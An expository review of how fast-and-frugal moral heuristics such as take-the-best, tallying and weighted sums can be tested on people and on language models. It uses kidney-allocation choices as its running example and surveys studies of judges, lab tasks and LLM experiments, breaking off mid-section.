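# Testing whether AI agents use moral heuristics: controlled environments and model internals

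## What a moral heuristic claims and what would test it

A heuristic is a decision rule that by design uses only part of the available information. Psychologists have studied such rules in ordinary judgments, such as guessing which of two tennis players will win a match. Fast-and-frugal accounts of morality apply the idea to behavior that people call right or wrong, such as sharing money, donating organs, or obeying an order to hurt somebody. According to these accounts, people in such situations seldom weigh everything that matters. They follow a short rule that needs very little information, and whether the rule leads to good behavior depends on their surroundings.

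### Social heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2008), in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?*, described heuristics as "explanations of actual behavior" and denied that they are ideals. His *Moral Satisficing* (2010) developed this into a general view of moral behavior. He uses "satisficing", a term Herbert Simon brought into decision research, for any strategy that ignores information and needs little computation.

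The opposing picture is maximizing, which means listing every consequence of every option, multiplying the value of each by its probability, and choosing the option with the highest total. Gigerenzer objects that this works only in "small worlds", where the decision maker knows all the options, consequences and probabilities. Elsewhere the numbers are estimates, and errors in them can do more harm than leaving information out. For example, splitting money equally over N funds can beat a Nobel-winning optimization method, because the method's settings have to be estimated from past returns. With 50 funds, it would need about 500 years of data to come out ahead. He offers this as an analogy for morality, but moral choices often lack a measurable score like an investment's return.

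He names four rules as a starting point: people stay with a default if there is one, do what most of their peers do, divide a resource equally, and play tit-for-tat in repeated dealings, being kind at first and then copying the partner's last move. None of these is specifically moral, so he avoids the phrase "moral heuristic", but it is a handy name for a heuristic used in a morally significant choice. When the German town of Schönau made green electricity the default, almost everyone stayed with it, although nearly half the citizens had strongly opposed its introduction. In towns where conventional power was the default, about 1% chose green.

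The same rule can also turn out well or badly. Parents who divide each day's attention equally between two children will give both the same total over a childhood. With three children, the middle one gets less than the others, because the eldest and the youngest each have years with fewer siblings at home. This illustrates the thesis of ecological rationality, that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the structure of the environment in which someone uses it.

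Gigerenzer's central example is organ donation. By his figures, about 28% of Americans and 12% of Germans were potential donors, compared with 99.9% of the French and Austrians. In his view, most people in all these countries follow the same rule, "If there is a default, do nothing about it", and the results differ because the legal defaults differ. Germans are donors only if they opt in, whereas the French are donors unless they opt out. Generosity is unlikely to differ that much between neighboring countries. Ignorance does not explain the gap either, since the Netherlands sent 12 million letters to a population of 16 million with practically no effect.

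The data come from Johnson and Goldstein (2004), *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, which also reports an online experiment. It asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state. Consent was about twice as high when donation was the default as when it was not, and 79% of people who had to choose without a default said yes. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so physical effort cannot fully explain the difference. Johnson and Goldstein give three possible reasons for sticking with a default. People may take it as a recommendation, want to avoid the effort or unpleasantness of deciding, or feel the loss from a change more strongly than the gain. These reasons involve different kinds of reasoning. Someone who reads the default as official advice is treating it as evidence, while someone who compares losses with gains is weighing. Yet the donor register records all of these people the same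 way as someone who simply leaves defaults alone.

A large rise in registration also need not bring a large rise in donation. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default is associated with 16.4 deceased donors per million people instead of 14.1. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, had better data on this question because they could track six places that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 and compare them with 18 countries that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and living donors fell by 29%. The finding about who stays on a register still holds up, but it now looks doubtful that switching to opt-out yields more organs.

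### Three rules and one kidney

The default rule uses a single piece of information. Most moral choices offer several, which makes the differences between rules sharper. A cue is a piece of information about an option that could be used in a decision, such as a patient's age. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2007) build heuristics from three parts. A search rule determines which cues the decision maker looks for and in what order. A stopping rule ends the search. A decision rule turns the cues found into a choice.

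Suppose each cue scores 1 if its value is favorable and 0 if it is unfavorable. Three rules for choosing between two options are then easy to state.

- **Take-the-best** checks the cues in a fixed order, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and chooses the option that scores 1 on it.
- **Tallying** adds up each option's scores, with every cue counting the same, and chooses the option with the higher count.
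- **A weighted sum** multiplies each score by a weight for that cue, adds the results (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ), and chooses the option with the higher total. Weak cues together can outweigh a strong one.

In its original form, take-the-best orders cues by validity, which is the share of pairs in which a cue points to the correct answer, counting only pairs that differ on that cue. Calculating validity therefore requires a correct answer, such as who won a tennis match. There is no agreed answer to who should get a kidney, so in a moral case the cues have to be ordered some other way, presumably by how much each one matters to the person choosing.

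Kidneys are a good case to work through because researchers have used them often. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient an allocation policy ought to consider. Age, health-related behavior and general health came up most. They then asked 289 other people to choose between fictional patients who differed on these three points. One of their pairs looks like this:

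| Cue | Patient A | Patient B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 | 70 | A |
| Drinking before diagnosis | 5 drinks a day | 1 drink a month | B |
| General health | skin cancer in remission | no other major problem | B |

Take-the-best, with age first in the order, gives the kidney to Patient A based on age alone, without checking drinking or cancer. Tallying counts one cue for A and two for B, so B gets the kidney. The weighted sum's choice depends on its weights. With a weight of 3 for age and 2 for each of the other cues, B wins by 4 to 3. If the weight of age is raised to 5, A wins by 5 to 4. This is the same choice that take-the-best makes, but the weighted sum uses every cue to reach it.

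Defining a cue also takes care. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), almost all participants brought up age without prompting, but many meant it as a stand-in for life expectancy, and two wanted it to count only against patients much older than the rest. If the description states life expectancy, people who use age as a stand-in should stop using it, while people who think the young have a stronger claim should still use it.

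### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Saying that somebody uses take-the-best can mean that the rule predicts the person's choices. It can also mean that the person actually follows the rule's steps, so they look at age, see a difference, and stop. This stronger reading is a process claim, meaning a claim about the steps that produce a choice. Economists often make only the weaker kind of claim, that people behave as if they maximized something, and leave open how people actually decide.

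Gigerenzer defines a heuristic as "a mental process that ignores part of the available information" and warns against confusing process with outcome. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Wie funktioniert Intuition?*, call fast-and-frugal heuristics "process models", and Gigerenzer (2023), in *Moral Intuition*, wants to explain the processes underlying moral intuition, whereas others take intuition as given. So a study that shows only that take-the-best predicts people's choices does not show that they use the process it describes, which is part of the theory.

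The choice rates for Patients A and B in the kidney survey don't show whether respondents weighed the patients' traits. Freedman and colleagues report that, across all the comparisons in which each profile appeared, respondents chose Patient B's 56.1% of the time and Patient A's 43.5%. If everyone had used take-the-best in the order age, drinking, health, the rates would have been 43% for B and 57% for A, the reverse of the observed order. If everyone had tallied and tossed a coin for ties, they would have been 71% and 29%. A weighted sum with weights of 3, 2 and 2 gives 57% and 43%, close to the reported rates. But a crowd in which half the people use take-the-best and half tally gives the same result, although nobody in it weighs anything. A direct choice between A and B would distinguish the two crowds, because the mixed crowd would split evenly and the weighers would all choose B.

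### What a test needs

A test has to start from a heuristic that the researcher fixed in advance, because the theory offers so many that it is easy to find one that fits the result afterwards. Gigerenzer discusses a rerun of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a stranger electric shocks. In one version, a second participant, secretly working with the experimenter, refused to go on. Two heuristics could apply in that situation, imitating a peer and following an authority. In that version 63% continued, compared with 70% of those who had seen nobody refuse, so most seem to have followed the authority. Had most people stopped, imitation would have explained the result equally well. Gigerenzer concedes that such examples do not amount to a systematic theory of which surroundings trigger which heuristic. Until one exists, the researcher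 has to write down beforehand which heuristic should apply and, for take-the-best, the order of the cues, since even three cues can be ordered in six ways.

Testing the rule also requires a specific rival rule and discriminating pairs, which are pairs of options on which the two rules predict different choices. Such pairs can be rare. Three cues with two values each make eight patient profiles and 28 pairs, and Freedman and colleagues showed every respondent all 28. In 19 of them, one patient is at least as good as the other on every cue, so any sensible rule gives the same answer. In six more, tallying ends in a tie. Of the remaining three, only the pair in the table distinguishes age-first take-the-best from tallying. If take-the-best predicted most of the choices in this set, that would mainly show that people prefer a patient who is at least as good as the other on every cue.

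*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that writes each theory as a small program, designs choices on which two theories disagree, collects answers, and revises the theory that does worse. The choices are between products with expert ratings rather than moral options, but the rules are the same three. In one trial run, the system started with take-the-best and tallying, while the simulated participants actually used a weighted sum. Their answers on the discriminating pairs fell between the two predictions, somewhat nearer to tallying. The system treated this as evidence that both theories were wrong and proposed the weighted sum. Discriminating pairs can only count against rules that someone has included, and a researcher who simply picked the better of the two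 starting theories would have chosen tallying.

Last, the theory ought to predict how behavior changes when the environment does, because that is its most distinctive claim. If people follow the default rule, reversing the default should reverse their choices, and if it is removed, they should have to use another rule. For rules with several cues, Todd and Gigerenzer say that take-the-best suits environments in which a few cues are much more useful than the rest and the cues carry overlapping information, while tallying suits environments in which the cues are about equally useful and overlap little. People who adapt should switch between these rules as the environment changes, unlike people who apply one set of weights everywhere.

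Judging whether a moral heuristic is "useful" requires a measure of success. For kidneys, one measure could be years of life gained and another could be equal treatment of old and young. Giving the kidney to the younger patient could do well on the first and badly on the second. Gigerenzer says that his theory does not set people's moral goals. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) replied to him in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* that heuristics lead to moral errors as well, but that dispute cannot be settled without some agreement on what an error is. Even without that agreement, an experiment can test whether behavior shifts with the environment in the way the theory predicts.

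### AI agents as test subjects

Researchers have begun to give AI systems the same kind of choice. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models short written descriptions of two patients, with details such as past crimes, dependents, drinks per day and expected years of life, and allowed only the answers "Choose Patient A" and "Choose Patient B". The system Jagadish and colleagues built can present the same task to people and to language models.

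A language model is a neural network that reads text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To calculate these probabilities, it computes a very large set of intermediate numbers called activations. Software picks a continuation according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to build an answer. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so its output can also trigger actions such as searching a database, opening a patient's file or sending a message. The result of each action is returned to the model as more text.

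The case for testing moral heuristics on AI agents rests on three claims, all of which still need examining. The first is that an experimenter can specify the environment exactly, including every word the agent receives. The second is that the experimenter can delete a cue, such as the line about drinking, keep everything else the same, and run the case again on a system with no memory of the first run. The third is that the experimenter can read the system's internal activations and even change them in the middle of a decision.

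Gigerenzer asks researchers to study moral behavior in natural surroundings as well as in hypothetical problems, because hypothetical problems remove the uncertainty about options and consequences that real ones have. A three-line kidney vignette is exact partly because it removes that uncertainty. Deleting a line can also convey information, if a description that doesn't mention drinking reads like that of a patient who hardly drinks. Model activations are harder to interpret because they come without labels. When all three cues are in the text, the network processes all of it before producing the first word of an answer, so there is no observable step that corresponds to searching or stopping. Saying that a model "ignored" the drinking can then only mean that the drinking made no difference to the choice, which is a weaker claim than the take-the-best claim that a person never looked at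 that cue.

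## How far tests on people have got

Researchers have tried for decades to show that people leave cues unused. Court files are useful for this because they record both the facts of a case and the decision. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared how well a simple heuristic and a weighted sum predicted bail decisions in two London courts. When an English court adjourns a criminal case, the magistrates release the defendant, with or without conditions, or keep the defendant in custody. Due process calls for them to weigh all the relevant facts, but the heuristic predicted their decisions better than the weighted sum did in both courts.

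### Bail decisions and traffic sentences

This "matching heuristic" resembles take-the-best, but it judges a single case instead of choosing between two options. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) describe how to build it in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*. Each cue has a critical value that points to a punitive decision, such as the prosecution opposing bail. The rule checks up to k cues in a fixed order, predicts a punitive decision at the first critical value, and ignores the rest. If it finds no critical value, it predicts a lenient decision. Using part of the cases, the researcher ranks each cue by how often the court made a punitive decision when that cue had its critical value, then picks the k that correctly predicts the most decisions in those cases.

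The competing rule, often called Franklin's rule, computes a weighted sum and predicts a punitive decision when the total reaches a threshold. Researchers then cross-validate both rules by testing them on cases not used to build them, because a rule can fit accidental patterns in the cases it was built on.

In London, the cues that made the heuristic successful were earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Dhami described this as "passing the buck". The earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, so it seems unlikely that everyone had simply reacted to the same facts. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) had also given magistrates hypothetical cases. Some relied on cues from outside the law on bail but did not report these cues as influential.

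Leiser and Schatzberg repeated the comparison on 639 closed files from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town and did not reproduce the result. They combined the fine, the license suspension and the prison term into one severity score and counted the harsher half of the sentences as punitive, so guessing would be right about half the time. They built each model on a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and did this 50 times. The matching heuristic did significantly worse than a properly weighted sum in the form Dhami used, and practically tied with it in its best form.

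Leiser and Schatzberg's modeling choices differed from Dhami's in several ways, including how they set the critical value, the cue value taken to predict severe punishment. Suppose a court punishes 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women severely. Dhami's method uses the count, which makes "male" the critical value, while using the proportion makes it "female". The count settles more cases at the first cue, but less accurately, and switching to proportions raised the heuristic's correct predictions from 57% to 61%. Leiser and Schatzberg also added combinations of cues, because one judge gave punitive sentences to 89% of the Arab defendants who stayed away from court. Adding combinations raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

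The psychologist Arndt Bröder had objected that the number of cues could vary in Dhami's heuristic but not in the weighted sum, which had to use them all. When Leiser and Schatzberg let the number vary in the weighted sum too, it needed fewer cues but became no more accurate. They also changed the weights. If a court punishes 75% of the defendants with some trait and 70% of those without it, the trait hardly matters, but Dhami's method gives it a weight of 0.75. They used the difference between the two rates instead, which in this example is 0.05.

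Of these changes, only the weights look like a possible reason why the heuristic outperformed the weighted sum in London. Going by the count handicaps the heuristic, and the freedom to drop cues did not make the weighted sum more accurate. But weights taken from proportions lie close together, from about 0.5 to 0.9 in the traffic files. Two weak cues therefore outweigh the strongest one. A weighted sum like that will do badly in a court where one cue dominates, so a magistrate who considered every fact but gave the prosecution's request an enormous weight would look like a user of the heuristic. The courts also differed, because London magistrates had other officials' decisions to follow and the cues in the traffic study included nothing comparable.

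Both rules predicted the traffic judges' decisions correctly only about 60% of the time, perhaps partly because of the severity score. Leiser and Schatzberg asked four traffic lawyers to rate 54 punishments, but the lawyers disagreed so much about how a fine compares with a suspension that the researchers used equal weights instead. The matching heuristic used fewer than two cues on average and the weighted sum used between six and nine, but they were almost equally accurate. We therefore can't tell from the files which rule the judges used, if they used either. Both judges declined to discuss how they decide.

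### Classifying people by their choices

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the cases and concentrate on discriminating pairs. Bröder's method compares a person's choices with each candidate rule's predictions, allows for occasional slips, and assigns the person to the rule that makes the choices most likely. Suppose people slip 10% of the time, and someone's choices match take-the-best on eight of ten discriminating pairs and tallying on the other two. Those choices are 9⁶, or about 530,000, times as likely under take-the-best as under tallying. With only three pairs, two matching take-the-best and one matching tallying, the ratio is 9.

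Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, review experiments that used this method with a stock-market game, in which players repeatedly choose between companies on the basis of yes-or-no cues. In one experiment, 60% of the players were classified as take-the-best users, but only 26% were in another group that had to count the nines in a stream of digits while playing. If people turn to heuristics to save effort, that share should have risen. Take-the-best earned slightly more in this game, and Bröder and Newell conclude that the distracted players failed to work that out. In their view, combining a few visible cues is easy, and the demanding part is deciding which rule to use.

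People who were new to a game did adapt to it. Across 11 experimental conditions, the proportion of people using take-the-best rose with how much the rule earned relative to a weighted sum, with a correlation of 0.83. This is good evidence that people switch strategies as ecological rationality calls for, although the task was picking stocks.

It is less clear that people switch between separate rules. They may always use one rule, collecting evidence until it passes a threshold. When the threshold is low, one cue is enough and their choices look like take-the-best, but when it is high, they go on to further cues and their choices look like a weighted sum. Bröder and Newell concede that the data did not clearly show which account is right.

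### Recording what people look up

Mouselab, a computer method for studying how people search for information, hides each piece of information in a closed cell on the screen and records which cells a person opens and in what order. This record shows where the person stopped searching, which their choices alone do not. Researchers can give an AI agent the same kind of task.

In *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, Newell and Shanks (2003) used a similar screen and charged players for each cue. In their first experiment, 16 people practiced with four cues for 60 rounds and then chose between two companies in 120 more. A cue cost 1p, and a correct choice earned 5p in one group and 10p in the other. Someone using take-the-best should stop buying as soon as a cue differs between the companies. In rounds where they bought anything, players kept buying after that point 15% of the time in the 5p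 group and 64% in the 10p group. Even the 15% figure makes players look closer to take-the-best than they were, because some mostly guessed and others searched in the wrong order. Only one of the 16 behaved like a take-the-best user throughout.

The third experiment was the most favourable to the heuristic, because Newell and Shanks told 24 players how the cues ranked and removed chance from the outcomes. Eleven players searched in the right order and seldom bought an unnecessary cue. Accuracy alone would not have shown the difference between two of the players, who were each right in 91.6% of rounds. One bought every cue every time and earned £0.75, while the other never bought an unnecessary cue and earned £3.47.

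How the cues are presented also affects whether people use take-the-best. In eight of the 120 pairs, take-the-best leads to the wrong company because the weaker cues together outweigh the best one. When players had to buy the cues one at a time, 46% made the take-the-best choice on all eight. When Newell and Shanks showed them the same pairs on paper with every cue visible, only 8% did. A written kidney case also shows everything at once, so it may discourage the heuristic it is meant to detect.

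A person may open a cell without using what was in it. Newell and Shanks answer that nobody had a reason to pay for information they meant to ignore. But in a later experiment that Bröder and Newell describe, 38% of participants kept buying a cue that was objectively useless, so buying a cue at least does not show that it helped.

In experiments where people had to recall the cues from memory, those whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer the more cues the rule would have required them to recall. This is some evidence that they actually followed the rule, and it is stronger than the evidence from their choices alone, because response times were not used to classify them.

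### Explicitly moral judgments

Most of this work is about shares, cities and similar questions of fact. *Predicting moral judgments of corporate responsibility with formal decision heuristics* (2009) is one of very few studies that have fitted a formal heuristic to plainly moral judgments. Participants judged which of two companies had dealt more fairly with the consequences of the financial crisis, and the researchers tested a weighted sum, a rule with equal weights, and a rule like take-the-best. All three predicted the choices of most participants better than chance. This makes it reasonable to model moral judgments with such rules, but it doesn't show which rule people used.

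Tyszka and Zaleskiewicz, in *The strength of emotions in moral judgment and decision-making under risk*, drew on the priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between gambles by considering one reason at a time. They found that people respond to the numbers describing a risk when breaking a moral norm does not arouse strong negative emotions. This finding concerns which cues affect a moral choice and gives little evidence about the steps people follow in using them.

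The closest modeling of individuals again concerns kidney allocation. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from two earlier studies. Their model first edits each cue, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then adds up the results. On choices held back from the fitting, it was right 90% of the time in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the cues into a probability.

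Cousins and colleagues also simulated decision makers whose rules they knew. One gave a patient a point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, a point for having any dependents, and a point for having waited more than six years, with some random noise added to the difference in points. The editing model recovered both cut-offs and predicted 76% of this decision maker's choices. Logistic regression cannot represent a cut-off, but it still predicted 74%. A model with the wrong process therefore predicted almost as well, and the difference would be easy to miss in a real person's record, which is much shorter than the 1,000 choices simulated here.

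The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* give some evidence for the editing. Half of the 20 participants described cut-offs or similar treatments of a cue, some dismissed small differences between patients, and some counted points. But four participants counted waiting time only when it fell between 5 and 10 years, a cut-off they got from the interviewers, who had told everybody that patients on dialysis live that long on average.

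### Cooperation under time pressure

Other researchers have tested whether moral behavior is intuitive, without specifying the rule behind it. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) had anonymous groups of four play an economic game. Each player could keep a sum of money or put some of it into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. The group earns most if everybody contributes, but each player earns most by keeping the money. Players who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least that long. Rand and colleagues suggested that people bring cooperative habits from daily life, where cooperation usually benefits them, and become greedier when they have time to reflect.

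The original analysis left out everyone who broke the time limit. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) ran 21 replications, with the analysis planned in advance. Among players who kept to the limits, the hurried group again contributed more, this time by 10.4 percentage points. But 65.9% of the hurried players had missed the deadline. With everybody included, the difference was −0.4 points, compared with 8.6 points in the original data.

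Excluding players who took longer than 10 seconds undoes the random assignment, because those who answer in time may have been more generous to begin with. The replication found no evidence that time pressure itself makes people cooperate. Even a positive result would not have shown that people were using a heuristic, since 10 seconds is long enough to weigh a gain against a loss. The closest equivalent test for a language model is to run it with and without written reasoning.

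### Limits of testing people

People get tired, so each can judge only a limited number of cases. The kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues had only one pair that distinguished age-first take-the-best from tallying, and a single choice could reflect either a rule or a slip. Asking again doesn't reliably settle which, because people may remember their first answer or change their minds. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* deliberately used two pairs on which many people in an earlier study had given different answers at different times, and 4 of its 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview.

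Earlier trials also affect later ones. In one of the stock-market experiments that Bröder and Newell review, the payoffs changed after 80 rounds, and most players kept to their old rule even when the experimenters gave them a hint. If a researcher puts one person through two environments, habits from the first can therefore affect the results in the second. Using different people for each environment avoids this, but people differ widely in the rules they prefer, and the researchers tested 15 personality dimensions and found none that explained why.

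Experimenters mostly don't know what participants learned before an experiment, and it is hard to control what they learn during it. After 60 practice rounds with four cues, only one of Newell and Shanks's 16 participants both rated the cues in the right order of usefulness and searched them in that order. With moral cues such as age or a criminal record, participants already hold opinions formed over a lifetime, which no experimenter has recorded.

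A researcher cannot make someone forget a cue they already know. For example, a magistrate who has heard that the prosecution opposes bail cannot decide the same case again without that knowledge. Telling the magistrate to disregard it would test how well they can disregard information. Asking whether it mattered is also unreliable, since the magistrates in Dhami's thesis did not report the extra-legal cues as influential. The researcher can give the case without the prosecution's view to other magistrates, but this measures an average effect across people, and a claim about the decision process has to hold for the individual.

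## Choice experiments that vary the cues

In the simplest experiments on language models, researchers vary the cues across many cases, record the choices, and check which rule fits them. How much the choices can reveal depends partly on arithmetic that is the same for people and machines, as an example with three kidney cues shows.

### What 28 pairs can tell apart

Take-the-best and a weighted sum make the same choice in all 28 pairs of the eight patient profiles if take-the-best checks age, then drinking, then general health, and the sum gives them weights of 4, 2 and 1. Each profile can be written as three digits, with a 1 or a 0 for each cue in that order. The weighted sum is then the value of those digits read as a binary number, so 100 scores 4 and 011 scores 3. Take-the-best compares the digits from left to right and decides on the first difference, which is also how one finds the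 larger of two binary numbers of equal length.

Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* gives the general condition under which a weighted sum of yes/no cues always chooses the same option as take-the-best. The condition is that the weights are "noncompensatory", meaning each one is larger than the sum of all the weights below it, as 4 is larger than 2 + 1. The first cue that separates two options then decides the choice, even if every later cue favors the other option.

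Weights of 4, 3 and 2 break the condition because 3 + 2 is more than 4, but they change the choice in only one pair: Patient A, the young heavy drinker with past cancer, and Patient B, the old light drinker in good health. In that pair, drinking and health both favor the older patient and together outweigh age. Age still outweighs either cue alone, and drinking still outweighs health when two patients are the same age.

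| Rule | Patient A (100) | Patient B (011) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best, age first | favored by age | not favored by age | A |
| Weighted sum 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Weighted sum 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 5 | B |
| Tallying | 1 | 2 | B |

Someone who reliably chooses Patient B is not using age-first take-the-best. Choosing Patient A fits that rule, but it also fits a weighted sum with a large enough weight on age. Adding more yes/no cues does not remove this ambiguity, because noncompensatory weights exist for any number of cues. However, the weighted sum then needs more extreme weights. With ten cues, the largest weight must be more than 256 times the smallest.

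Cases sampled at random from ordinary life are also unlikely to show which rule a decision maker used, because the rules nearly always pick the same option. Şimşek fitted weighted sums to 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, sports and transportation. When every cue had only two values, an average of 17% of the fitted sums had noncompensatory weights, but the first cue that differed between the options pointed to the same option as the full sum in 93% of pairs.

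### Graded cues and output probabilities

One way to tell the two rules apart is to use cues that come in degrees. If age is the top cue, a patient who is one year younger gets the kidney under strict take-the-best, no matter how much they drink. In a weighted sum, a large enough difference in drinking outweighs a small enough age gap.

But a sensible user of take-the-best might ignore a gap of one year, going by age only if the gap is at least 10 years and otherwise choosing the lighter drinker. If the older patient drinks less, both this threshold rule and weighing can switch from the older patient to the younger as the age gap grows, so a single switch does not distinguish them. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to vary both cues. Suppose a weighted sum counts a year of age as 1 point and a daily drink as 3. If the older patient has four fewer drinks a day, the weighted sum switches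 to the younger patient once the age gap passes 12 years. With eight fewer drinks, it switches at 24 years. The threshold rule switches at 10 years in both cases.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) used graded cues on a large scale in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, though the choices were about shopping. Models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product. In one set of questions the premium price rose in ten steps up to double, and in another the described quality changed in five small steps. For all ten models in this analysis, a higher price made the premium version less attractive and higher quality made it more attractive. On average, doubling the price ratio lowered premium choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44. The two versions always differed in both price and quality, so a model strictly following take-the-best would have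 used only one of these cues. These results therefore count against take-the-best, at least for products.

The other way to distinguish two rules that make the same choices is to look at the probabilities behind those choices. A lower-ranked cue can change how strongly a model favors Patient A without changing which patient it favors. A common formula for noisy choice, which Jagadish and colleagues use for tallying, turns a difference d between two scores into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where a larger β means less noise. With a β of 1 and weights of 4, 2 and 1, Patient A leads Patient B by 4 to 3, which gives a 73% probability of choosing Patient A. If Patient B also drank heavily and had had cancer, the lead would be 4 to 0 and the probability 98%. Take-the-best with a constant error rate gives the same probability in both pairs, because it decides both on age alone.

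Researchers can estimate a model's choice probabilities by asking it the same question repeatedly, but the estimate is rough. A model that picks Patient A in 30 out of 30 runs could still have a 10% chance of picking Patient B on any given run. Reading the probabilities directly is better where the developer allows it. Sun and colleagues had to leave GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their analysis of price and quality because these models' probabilities were not available.

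A cue can shift a model's probabilities without serving as a reason for its choice. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) measures how text irrelevant to a dilemma changes the probability of the action that follows a moral rule. The effects varied across models but seemed to depend on both the text's emotional tone and the rule at stake. An experimenter who edits the line about drinking therefore needs a baseline, such as the shift from changing the patient's initials. A shift well above that baseline shows only that the cue affected the output, and finding out how requires making changes inside the network.

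### Models that always favor the younger patient

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave language models the 28 pairs of patient profiles from the survey by Freedman and colleagues. Each model went through the set 30 times, with the pairs in random order and the two patients' positions swapped in half of the comparisons. For each model, the researchers ranked the profiles by win rate, the percentage of comparisons each profile won, and inferred the model's priorities from the ranking. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind today's.

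Two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, ranked all four younger profiles above all four older ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker. Dickerson and colleagues write that the DeepSeek models consistently favored the younger patient and that the other two always chose the lighter drinker. They compare this with lexicographic ordering, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Take-the-best is a rule of this type.

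The people in the original survey behaved differently. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) lists a score for each patient profile, fitted so that the chance of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. Patient A's profile scores 0.036 and Patient B's 0.070, so the fitted model predicts that about 66% of people would choose Patient B. On a logarithmic scale, the scores roughly follow a weighted sum with weights of 4 for age, 3.3 for drinking and 2.1 for health, close to the 4, 3 and 2 of the worked example. These weights describe the group, but Freedman emphasizes that individuals differ a good deal, and she went on to fit a distribution of weights.

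A model that always favors the younger patient may still be weighing all three cues. Sixteen of the 28 pairs include a younger and an older patient. In nine of these, the younger patient is at least as good on the other two cues, so any sensible rule would choose them. In six more, the younger patient wins as long as age has the largest weight. Only the choice between Patient A and Patient B tests whether age outweighs drinking and health together. If a model chooses Patient A, the younger of the two, its weights cannot be 4, 3 and 2, but they can be 4, 2 and 1. Dickerson and colleagues say only that the behavior closely resembles lexicographic ordering, and these pairs cannot support a stronger claim.

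The published win rates also show that "always" is approximate. When choosing between a younger and an older patient, DeepSeek-R1 picked the older one roughly 4% of the time, and V3 did so about 3% of the time. The R1 figure comes from the four younger profiles' wins, which would total 22 in each run of 28 pairs if the model never preferred an older patient, but average about 21.4.

These exceptions may matter even though they are few. When R1 chose, Patient B's profile won 47% of its seven contests, or about 3.3 per run. Three of those wins should have come against the other older patients, who are no better than Patient B on any cue, which leaves about 0.3 wins per run against younger patients. If those all came against Patient A, the only pairing that tests the claim, then R1 gave Patient B the kidney over Patient A in about three runs out of ten.

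Gemini 2.0 Flash is an even weaker case. Its drinking-first ranking depends on a difference of one percentage point. The old light drinker with past cancer won 50% of contests, and the young heavy drinker in good health won 49%. Dickerson and colleagues repeated the test at a lower and a higher temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word), and the order of these two profiles reversed both times.

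Another of their experiments used different cues and smaller age gaps. In one of its 14 pairs, the kidney could go to a 32-year-old with two dependents or an 18-year-old with none. DeepSeek-V3 chose the 18-year-old in all 60 runs, but R1 chose the 32-year-old in 35% of its runs. A strict take-the-best rule that checks age first would not choose the 32-year-old. Either the smaller age gap or the dependents could explain R1's choices, since the 28 pairs had a 40-year gap and did not mention dependents.

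A model's cue order also depended on the conversation history. To imitate a survey, Dickerson and colleagues left each model's earlier questions and answers in view. When they removed this history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku went from putting drinking ahead of age to a strict priority for age. When Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health, they chose whichever the text called Patient A. So the label worked as a cue, and the earlier answers may have as well when the history was in view. A claim that a model uses take-the-best with age first is therefore incomplete without a description of how the experimenter presented the question.

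### Judging people by two acts

More direct evidence that models combine cues comes from judgments of character. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two people was morally better, with each person at first described by a single act. The researchers used the results to give each of the 229 acts an Elo rating, the chess system in which a win earns points, and more of them against a stronger opponent. They then had the models compare 160 profiles of people who had each done two of the acts. The models made 29,134 choices in total.

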